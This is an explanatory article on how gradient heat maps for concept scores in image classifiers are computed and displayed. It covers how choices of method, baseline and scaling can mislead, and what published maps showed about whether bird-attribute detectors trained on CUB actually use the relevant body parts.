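# Gradient heat maps for learned image concepts: how they are made, what they show about the region a concept uses, and the limits of judging by eye

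## Concept detectors in image classifiers and the question put to a heat map

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. Some classifiers also contain parts that score smaller properties, called concepts, such as a striped wing, an enlarged heart, or a bone spur in a knee X-ray. A concept detector is any part of an image model that gives a number, the concept score, for how strongly a concept is present in an image. Someone who sees a high score for "striped wing" will usually want to know whether it came from the wing. One way to find out is a gradient heat map, which colours each pixel by how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. How much the heat map can show depends on the kind of detector and the labels the detector learned from.

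### From pixels to scores

Most of the detectors in this literature are parts of convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, over the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds the results. Each kernel produces a new grid, called a channel, with high values where the local pattern fits the weights. All the channels of a layer together form its feature map. The next layer repeats the operation on this feature map, so it can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Many layers also move the window several steps at a time, which shrinks the grid. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) reduced bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each holding 128, 256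 or 512 numbers. A final stage combines these numbers into class scores. Training adjusts all the weights until the scores match the labels, and in an ordinary classifier nobody decides what each channel should represent.

Each number in a feature map depends on a patch of the input image, its receptive field. Pixels outside the patch have no effect on it whatever. For a plain stack of $L$ layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the patch as

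$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the kernel in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step, or stride, of layer $i$. Three layers with kernels three pixels wide and a stride of one see 7 pixels across. Give the first of them a stride of two and the figure becomes 11. Over dozens of layers this adds up fast: the same authors computed 212 pixels for VGG-16, a network from 2014, then 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3, both from 2015. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran Inception-v3 on bird photographs 299 pixels wide. So a position in the last feature map that lies over the bird's leg can carry information about its head, or about the branch.

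Pixels within the receptive field do not all influence an output equally, however. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, the same quantity used to make a gradient heat map. The influence fell away from the centre of the receptive field roughly like a bell curve. In their analysis, the width of the influential area grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. The derivation assumes uniform or random weights, though, and they observed that the influential area of some networks widens during training. The architecture sets an outer limit on where the evidence for a score can lie, but in many modern networks that limit takes in the whole image,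 so finding out which pixels matter requires examining the trained network and the particular image.

### Kinds of concept detector

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) distinguishes between methods that start with a concept a person has specified and methods that mine concepts from a network. Only the first kind produces detectors that have names from the outset.

To make a concept bottleneck model (CBM), Koh and colleagues resized one layer of an ordinary network to have exactly one unit for each concept on a human-made list. They added a training penalty whenever a unit's output disagreed with the label for its concept. The rest of the model predicts the class from those units alone. In their knee X-ray model, one of the ten units scores narrowing of the joint space on the inner side of the knee. It is named for that feature because it was trained to match radiologists' gradings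 of it.

A concept activation vector (CAV) also has a name, but an analyst creates the vector after the network is trained. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. To make a CAV for "striped", the analyst runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network and records the activations (the numbers a layer produces) at one chosen layer. The analyst then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary, and the further an image's activations lie along it, the higher the concept score. The CAV is named after whatever the analyst was collecting. Kim and colleagues warned that random images yield a CAV too, so they refitted each one, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose results were consistent. A CAV can still detect something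 narrower than its name suggests. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the example photographs showed suits and ties.

Single channels, or units, of an ordinary network can serve as concept detectors with nothing added. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes units in a scene classifier that match "tree", although no one had given the network a label for trees. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, named each unit after the human-labelled concept that best aligned with it. However, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that up to 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane", and that a match does not show what the unit contributes to the prediction.

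A prototype is a stored example of what one position in a feature map can look like. In the network of Chen and colleagues, each prototype is a list of numbers copied during training from one position in one training photograph. For a new image, the network computes the distance between the prototype and each position in the 7 by 7 grid, converts the distances into similarities, and keeps the highest as the score. A photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype from its own species and 1.447 on one from Brewer's sparrow. The network learned ten prototypes per species from species labels only, so each prototype comes with a species and a sample patch but no concept name. Chen and colleagues describe the two sparrow prototypes as heads, but that is their interpretation of the patches, and the score might depend on the crown, the beak or a stripe by the eye.

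The remaining kind is a direction that an algorithm finds without concept labels. The usual tool is now a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports one such direction, feature 511, that is most active on photographs of several bird species with a white throat and a darker area around the eye. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same technique recovered anatomical parts from ecological images without part labels. The number 511 is only an index, so a person or a model has to inspect the images and describe what the direction represents. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which summarises the top-scoring images for each direction.

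### The bird photographs and their two kinds of label

Much of the evidence about these detectors comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr. They used an online guide to identifying birds to draw up 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, including 15 attributes for belly colour. Crowdworkers also marked the position of 15 body parts in every image and noted whether each was visible. These part positions make CUB useful for testing heat maps because they show where the evidence for an attribute such as "leg colour" ought to be.

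The part positions are the median of five workers' clicks. The attributes for each image come from one worker, who was not a bird expert, and Koh and colleagues found them too noisy to use directly. One worker would call a species' belly red and another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore used a majority vote to replace the labels for individual photographs (instance-level) with labels for whole species (class-level). If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wing", then all of them get that label. They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312.

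Under this scheme every training photograph of a species has the same 112 answers, even if the bird is standing in long grass. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that hidden parts and differences in sex and age create exceptions. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that class-level and instance-level labels agree on only about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that workers were most certain about raises this to about 84 per cent, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement. Some of it comes from errors in the instance-level labels, such as labels for body and tail on a photograph that shows only a head. Much of it, though, comes from class-level labels for features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph, such as leg colour in one of their examples.

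A detector can match the class-level labels perfectly without using the leg at all, by recognising the species and, in effect, looking up its leg colour. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues had an average concept error of about 3 per cent on the bird attributes, or about 97 per cent agreement with the labels, well above the 82 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a detector that followed the visible evidence in each photograph would agree with the class-level labels about as often as the annotators did, and that any detector that agrees far more often must be using cues to the species. Concept accuracy therefore cannot show whether a detector uses the leg or recognises the species, so people turn to heat maps to find out.

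### Three questions behind one glance

Suppose a CUB photograph shows a bird with both yellow legs in plain view, and a classifier's leg-colour detector gives "yellow" a high score. In a heat map of that score, the bright area is on the bird's head. A viewer would naturally conclude that the detector uses the wrong part of the bird.

The map itself may be wrong. A heat map is faithful if it correctly shows what the score depends on. Suppose that turning the legs grey in an image editor makes the score drop sharply, while repainting the head does not change it. The detector then uses the legs, as its name implies, and the mapping method has highlighted the wrong place. Retraining the classifier because of that map would be a mistake.

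Now suppose the edits have the opposite effect: turning the legs grey leaves the score unchanged, and blurring the head lowers it. The map is faithful, but the detector is not grounded, because a detector is grounded only if its score depends on the visual evidence a person would use for that concept. On photographs like those in CUB, the name "leg colour" may still be a good guide to which birds score high, since the head identifies the species and the species has yellow legs. But it is a poor guide to why they score high, and it is wrong for a bird with dyed legs or an unfamiliar species with a similar head, because the detector ignores the legs.

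A bright area on the legs would not show that the score depends on leg colour, either. Even if the map correctly identifies the region, the score could depend on the thickness of the leg or the way the toes grip a branch. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the map cannot separate them. Measuring the score again after recolouring the legs, without changing their outline, could show whether colour matters. Mistaking shape for colour is less of a worry for a CBM unit, because it was trained on leg-colour labels, but it is a serious one for a prototype or a sparse-autoencoder direction that somebody called "leg colour" after looking at a handful of examples.

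In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew heat maps for leg colour in concept bottleneck models (CBMs). The maps missed the leg, and the researchers concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. In the same passage, they suspected that existing heat-map methods may be ill-suited to CBMs. Either explanation fits the maps. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works on CBMs. It separates what a concept means from how a model detects it, and finds that earlier work had left both largely implicit.

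### What people assume when they correct a score

Concept scores are meant for people to act on. In Koh and colleagues' example, a radiologist notices that the model has scored an X-ray artefact as a bone spur. She overwrites the score, and the model recomputes its grade for the knee. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded concept values, and replacing two of the ten scores cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes another repair, in which the detector misses the dots in an image and the user digitally enhances them until it responds. This repair can only work if the score depends on the dots.

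Saralajew and colleagues argue that overwriting a score is also unsafe, even though it bypasses the detector. If the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image, the class predictor learns to treat it as evidence about the species. A person who then corrects the score by looking at the beak supplies a value that means something different from the scores used in training. This argument concerns a precondition for corrections to work; they did not test corrections themselves. It also applies less to one of the training schemes of Koh and colleagues, in which the class predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives the detector's scores only when the model is in use. Corrections worked best on models trained this way, for both knees and birds, although Koh and colleagues suspected that part of the difference on birds came from their makeshift way of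 inserting corrected values into the other models.

Someone who reads only the concept scores can be misled however the class predictor is trained. If long grass hides a bird's legs and the score for yellow legs is high, the score can only reflect the leg color usual for birds that look like this one, but the reader will take it as an observation.

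## Computing a gradient heat map for a concept score

The leg-colour map with a bright patch on the bird's head results from a series of small decisions. Someone picks one number in the model, a program calculates how that number relates to every pixel, and further steps turn the results (about 268,000 for a colour photograph 299 pixels square) into a picture. Several of these decisions can move the bright patch, and some can create it.

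### From the concept score back to the pixels

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the score to differentiate is the output of one concept unit, such as "leg colour: yellow", because the species score mixes all the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues drew maps from the class back to the concepts and from each concept back to the pixels. Only the concept-to-pixel maps help show whether the leg-colour unit uses the leg. The score can also come from a channel or a direction inside the network.

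The program runs the photograph forward through the network and stores the activations. Then it works backwards. It puts a 1 at the chosen score and a 0 at every other output, and at each layer it multiplies the rates of change found so far by the rates for that layer, which is the chain rule of calculus. Most layers end in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. On the way back, a ReLU passes the gradient on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. The weights stay fixed throughout. At the input, the program has one number for each colour value of each pixel. For a concept score $s$ and an image $x$, it is

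$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the plain gradient map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented for class scores and called a saliency map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which raising one pixel's red value from 232 to 233 lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent, so the gradient is about −0.1 percentage points per step of red. Measuring every pixel this way would take one run of the network per pixel, plus one for the original image, whereas the backward pass computes all the gradients at once.

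A positive gradient means that slightly raising the pixel's value would raise the score, and a negative gradient means that slightly lowering it would. Because the gradient is a slope, it doesn't directly measure how much that pixel contributed to the current score. Mucsányi and colleagues find the underlying question artificial, since hardly anyone wants to know why a photograph's score differs from that of an imperceptibly altered copy.

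Plain gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient itself jitters. They moved an image along a line so short that its two ends looked the same to a person, and the gradient at one pixel changed sharply on the way even though the classification stayed correct. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the maps:

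$$\hat{M}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_i(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad* (2017) chose its settings by how the maps looked. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range looked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise pushes some pixel values outside the range an image can have, which adds more noise to the map, in a proportion as high as 12.6 per cent in one experiment.

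### Dividing the score among the pixels

A slope can be steep at a pixel that contributes little. Multiplying it by the pixel's value gives something closer to a contribution:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, this product is exactly what each input adds to the score. In a deep network, it is an estimate, based on the local slope, of how far the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) notes that zero is therefore a hidden point of comparison. The colour that zero represents depends on how the program prepares the image. It is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and greyish if the program first subtracts the average of the training images, as is usual for large photograph collections. A pixel at zero always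 gets a zero in the map, whatever the detector does with it.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) proves that the products of pixel values and their gradients add up to the score in a ReLU network with no bias terms, the constants that layers usually add to their sums. In such a network, doubling every pixel value doubles the score, and more generally $s(\lambda x) = \lambda s(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$, at $\lambda = 1$, gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial s/\partial x_i = s(x)$. Real networks have biases, but for a photograph run through VGG-19, the totals were still roughly linear in the scores. Biases can also make the products jump abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a single ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input. The input's contribution is zero when the input is just below 10 but slightly over 10 when it is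 just above, with the bias then contributing minus 10, although the output has barely changed.

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and fade the photograph up from it in a straight line:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

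For each pixel, the program averages the gradients from every stage of the fade and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in value. The resulting values satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the difference between the two scores, $s(x) - s(x')$, so their total can be used to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of that difference, and they advise adding steps if the gap is larger.

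They recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. Each concept needs its own check, since a detector for "black wing" might respond to a black image. A black baseline has a second drawback for this concept, because a black pixel matches the baseline, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and so is the pixel's value in the map. Mucsányi and colleagues make this point about a black camera. The same problem affects a crow's wing, where the detector could rely entirely on the black feathers while the blackest of them stayed dark in the map. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing-pattern maps, which avoids this problem but makes the map depend on which noise the program drew.

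The straight path is also a choice, since many other paths from baseline to photograph satisfy completeness and yield different maps. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes one to replace it. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with a theorem that it is the only path method that always gives equal shares to inputs that play the same role. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply other sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely.

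Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the score, but it does so by bookkeeping from layer to layer. The program starts with the score as a stock of "relevance" at the output and hands it down. In the basic rule, given in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

from the neurons $j$ above it. If a neuron holds a relevance of 8 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 6 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel values again add up to the score. The rule behaves badly when contributions nearly cancel. With 3 and −2.9, the same 8 units turn into 240 and −232. Practitioners therefore modify it. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, 0.001 in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), and the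 gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle layers and a special rule for the pixels.

LRP differs from gradient times input mainly because of these additions. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that for a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, LRP in its original form reduces to gradient times input. An LRP map is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker also states the rules.

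### A beak pixel and a leg pixel

A detector with two inputs shows how far apart correct maps can lie. Let

$$s = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

where $x_1$ is the brightness of a beak pixel and $x_2$ that of a leg pixel. Both are 1 in the photograph, and the baseline is black, (0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this kind to illustrate saturation, the state in which a score has reached its ceiling.

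The two pixels add up to 2, well past the ceiling of 1, so a slight change to either leaves $s$ at 1. The plain gradient is therefore 0 for both, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with noise of 0.2 on each pixel, the sum drops below 1 in only about one noisy copy in 5,000.

Integrated Gradients brightens both pixels together from 0 to 1. The score $s$ rises until the halfway point, with a slope of 1 for each pixel, and is flat after that. The average slope is 0.5 and each pixel travels a distance of 1, so each gets 0.5. The total is 1, which matches $s(1,1) - s(0,0)$. With five steps, the usual approximation gives each pixel 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1, so five steps are too few. With 51 steps, the total is 0.98.

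Removing the beak pixel by setting it to 0 gives $s = \min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so the score doesn't change. Removing only the leg pixel doesn't change it either. Removing both lowers $s$ from 1 to 0.

All these numbers are right, because each method measures something different. The gradient measures whether a slight change to a pixel would alter the score, and here it would not. Removal tests whether the score needs one pixel while the other stays, and here it does not. Integrated Gradients divides the one point by which the photograph outscores a black image between the two pixels, based on their contributions along the fade, and each gets half. Suppose the detector is named "leg colour". Someone who sees the beak lit up in the Integrated Gradients map can fairly conclude that the beak can raise the score, but would be wrong to expect covering only the beak to lower it. Someone who concludes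 from the blank gradient map that the detector uses neither part would also be wrong, because painting out both would lower the score.

The baseline matters even in this two-pixel example. A mid-grey baseline, (0.5, 0.5), already scores 1, the same as the input, so there is no difference in score to divide between the pixels, and Integrated Gradients gives both 0.

LRP's result also depends on how the network is wired. One network might compute $s$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ and another as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$. Their outputs agree for every pair of brightness values. Under the basic rule, the first wiring gives 0.5 to each pixel. In the second, the only hidden neuron is at zero, so it passes no relevance back and both pixels get 0 (with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious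 fault because the map depends on details that don't affect the model's output. Methods that use only true gradients don't have this fault.

A way of dividing the score among the inputs can meet every requirement so far and still look odd. For $s = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input. Another method, from economics, switches the inputs on one after the other, averages over both orders, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

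### Grad-CAM: a coarser map from a late layer

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its channels tend to respond to things like object parts and still keep their positions. For each channel $A^k$ of that layer, the program averages the gradient of the score over all $Z$ positions, which gives the channel one weight. It then adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

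$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU keeps only the positions that contribute positively to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

Selvaraju and colleagues allow any differentiable output as the score, so a concept unit's output can be used without changing the method. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) do this in *CE-FAM*. They also compute a map at every layer, because colours and textures may appear earlier in the network than objects. To choose a layer, they mask the 20 most important channels of each, one at a time, and keep the layer where the concept score falls most.

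How literally one can take the map's values depends on what follows the chosen layer. If the concept unit averages each channel over the whole grid and combines the averages with fixed weights, the cell values before the ReLU add up to the score, apart from a constant, and the map is an exact breakdown of the score by position. If more complicated layers follow, using a single weight per channel loses information. For example, a channel might respond to yellow anywhere in the picture, while the detector uses it only in the lower half, where legs usually are. Grad-CAM gives the channel one weight for the entire grid, so a yellow beak lights up along with the legs.

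The grid has only 14 by 14 cells in the VGG and AlexNet networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 16 pixels. A cell in a 7 by 7 grid spans 32, which can be wider than a small bird's leg. Software then enlarges the grid by interpolation, which gives the red blob its smooth contours. A bright cell over the leg may also have been activated by the head, if the head lies within the cell's receptive field. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by one from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues object that discarding negative values can hide inputs that lower the score.

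| Method | Size of the raw map | Meaning of one value before display |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One value per pixel and colour | Change in the score per small unit of change in the pixel |
| SmoothGrad | One value per pixel and colour | The same slope, averaged over noisy copies |
| Gradient times input | One value per pixel and colour | Estimated loss of score if the pixel went to zero |
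| Integrated Gradients | One value per pixel and colour | Share of the score difference between baseline and photograph |
| LRP | One value per pixel and colour | Share of the score under the chosen rules |
| Grad-CAM | One value per cell of the chosen layer | Activation at that cell, weighted by each channel's average effect on the score |

### The logit or the probability

A yes-or-no concept unit computes an unbounded number, the logit $z$, and then squeezes it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. Either can serve as the concept score. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, leaves it to students to find out whether the choice changes a plain gradient map. By the chain rule,

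$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every pixel, so it dims the whole map without changing its pattern. Once the display step stretches each map to full brightness, the probability and logit maps are identical. The same holds for Grad-CAM. But at a logit of 20, for example, single-precision arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1, so the factor becomes 0 and the probability map is blank.

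The factor matters a good deal when comparing photographs, because it is 0.24 when $p$ is 0.6 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. If the logit responds equally strongly to the leg in both pictures, the probability map of the confident one is about 24 times weaker, and on a common colour scale it would look as if the detector had stopped using the leg. The factor also matters when a method averages over several inputs. In SmoothGrad, the noisy copies that leave the detector undecided dominate the average. In Integrated Gradients, the part of the fade where $p$ rises through middle values counts most. The advice to use a baseline that scores near zero also means something different for probabilities than for logits, because a logit of zero is a probability of one half, at which the detector is undecided.

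Some models make the values of a concept compete. A softmax function turns the logits for "solid", "spotted" and "striped" into three probabilities that add up to 1. The choice then alters the pattern itself. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves for Grad-CAM, before its final ReLU, that

$$E^{\text{prob}}_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,\big(E^{\text{logit}}_c - E^{\text{logit}}_k\big)$$

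where $E_c$ is the map for value $c$. The probability map for "striped" is thus built from differences between the striped map and its rivals. If the wing raises all three logits equally, it cancels out, and what remains is whatever separates stripes from spots. A viewer who wants to know whether the detector looks at the wing at all should use the logit. To see why it chose stripes, the probability is better.

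Published advice conflicts on whether to compute a classifier's heat maps from logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests logits for Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish, and probabilities for Integrated Gradients. In the tests in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Grad-CAM-family methods tended to do better with probabilities, and path-integration methods did better with logits. Neither result concerns concept units, so anyone mapping them would do well to draw both versions and state which one is shown.

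### One map for a concept with several values

In CUB, "wing pattern" is a set of separate yes-or-no concepts, one for each pattern, and each concept has its own map. To get a single map for the wing pattern as a whole, Margeloiu and colleagues merged these maps in two ways, using a plain mean and a mean weighted by the softmax of the concept scores.

Suppose the logit gradients at one pixel are +0.6 for "striped" and −0.3 each for "solid" and "spotted". The plain mean is 0, so the pixel does not show up in the merged map even though it affects all three scores. If the program takes absolute values first, the mean is 0.4. If the weights are 0.9 for "striped" and 0.05 for each of the others, the weighted mean of the signed values is 0.51.

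The gradients cancel because the mean of several gradients is the gradient of the mean score. The signed plain mean therefore shows which pixels would raise or lower all the scores together, but little about what separates one pattern from another. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so no pixel can change their sum and the merged map is zero everywhere. Taking absolute values first avoids this, but then two thirds of the merged map comes from patterns that the bird may not have. The weighted mean stays close to the map of the top-scoring value, and is almost identical to it for a confident detector. Looking at the striped map on its own is a simpler way to find out whether the "striped" unit uses the wing.

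### From numbers to a coloured picture

For every method except Grad-CAM, each pixel still has three values, for red, green and blue. Mucsányi and colleagues list two common ways to reduce them to one, adding up the absolute values or keeping the largest. The choice can change which of two pixels ranks higher. A pixel with gradients of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.6 from the sum and 0.3 from the maximum, while a pixel with 0.35, 0 and 0 gets 0.35 from both. Adding the signed values is riskier for colour concepts, because opposite gradients cancel. If more red and less green would raise a "red belly" score equally, the gradients might be +0.5, −0.5 and 0, which add up to zero, so the pixel where redness affects the score most would disappear from the map.

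The sign raises the same problem for the map as a whole. Smilkov and colleagues kept the sign for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive gradient is always evidence for the digit. For everyday photographs, absolute values gave them clearer pictures. A dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign, though both are evidence of a ball. But absolute values make pixels that lower the score look the same as pixels that raise it. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign when they overlaid Integrated Gradients on a photograph of a retina, with green for positive and red for negative. Absolute values would have made the lesions uniformly bright, but the signed map showed positive edges and negative interiors, which suggests that the model relied on the boundary.

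Next comes clipping. A handful of pixels usually have far larger values than the rest, and a colour scale that includes them leaves the picture almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. Mucsányi and colleagues give the whole step as

$$m'_i = \min\!\left(\frac{m_i - m_{\min}}{P_{99} - m_{\min}},\; 1\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the pixel's value, $m_{\min}$ the smallest value in the map and $P_{99}$ the 99th percentile. The results run from 0 to 1 and become colours.

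Multiplying every $m_i$ by a thousand leaves the picture unchanged, so a detector that responds strongly to the leg and one that barely responds to anything can produce equally vivid maps. Subtracting the minimum also inflates small differences. If the values for the photograph lie between 0.00010 on the head and 0.00012 on the leg, the head comes out black and the leg fully bright, though the detector is only a fifth more sensitive to the leg. The cap hides differences at the top of the scale, so a pixel 50 times stronger than the 99th percentile looks no brighter than one just above it.

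Some methods clip the values at both ends. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets everything below the 80th percentile to the bottom of the scale and everything above the 99th to the top. In a 299-by-299-pixel photograph, that puts about 71,500 pixels at the bottom and 900 at the top, however strong or weak the map was. Nearly uniform values would therefore look like a small bright region on black, even though the darkened pixels held close to four fifths of the total.

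The last step, laying the colours over the photograph, can also mislead. In one of their displays, Sundararajan and colleagues multiply the photograph's pixels by the map, so a dark feather stays dark however large its value. A transparent colour layer avoids this. A colour bar with raw values, the same for every photograph, restores the lost scale, so a weak map looks weak. For Integrated Gradients, the maker can also print the score difference and the part of it that falls on the leg. Sundararajan and colleagues reported a similar breakdown for a model of molecules, in which pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs for −3 per cent.

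## What heat maps showed about bird, playing-card and X-ray concepts

The leg-colour maps that started the argument came from two concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which Margeloiu and colleagues trained in 2021 on CUB's 112 class-level concepts. In the independent model, the concept detectors learned from concept labels alone. In the joint model, they learned together with the class predictor, so training also favoured any information that helped to identify the species. A side experiment on knee X-rays suggests that joint detectors do pick up such extra information. Joint models with only one concept unit graded arthritis with a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, while a predictor given the true value of that concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, so the unit must have carried information beyond its concept.

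### Wings and legs in 2021

Margeloiu and colleagues made plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps for both bird models. The maps for solid, spotted and striped "wing pattern" spread over the entire bird, as did their average. None of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour", and the maps for "bill shape" did not highlight the bill.

The independent model's maps are more informative because its detectors never received species labels, so joint training can't explain why the maps missed the part. The detectors could still have picked up species information from the class-level concept labels.

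This is weak evidence for the broad conclusion that the concepts corresponded to nothing meaningful in the image. The paper prints maps for only a handful of training photographs, all of birds, on which both models had predicted the concept correctly, and it does not report how often a map hit or missed its part. The knee X-rays would have made a useful comparison because their concept labels were instance-level. Furby (2025), in *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, points out that it remained unclear whether the map methods caused the result, as Margeloiu and colleagues had suspected, and whether it held for other datasets.

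### Nearly the same map for different concepts

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) also made heat maps for CUB concepts, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their concept detectors agreed with the class-level labels 95 to 97 per cent of the time. Relevance again covered most of the bird, and the bird's eye often had the strongest values, positive or negative.

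For a picture of a Bewick's wren, the maps for "brown crown" (scored 0.9973) and "pointed wings" (scored 0.9980) looked much alike. In other pictures, maps for different concepts had the same pattern but with the colours swapped, so the areas that counted for a concept the model judged present counted against one it judged absent. On a picture of a Le Conte's sparrow, the model correctly scored the bill as shorter than the head although the bill was not visible.

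Occasionally a map highlighted the area a person would expect, as when one model's map for "dagger-shaped bill" marked the bill in a picture of an elegant tern. Furby and colleagues warn that this map could mislead someone who saw it "in isolation", because the same model's maps for other concepts highlighted the same area. Anyone who checked only one concept, as people usually do with heat maps, would have accepted the model's detector for it. Comparing it with maps of a few unrelated concepts for the same photograph would have exposed the problem.

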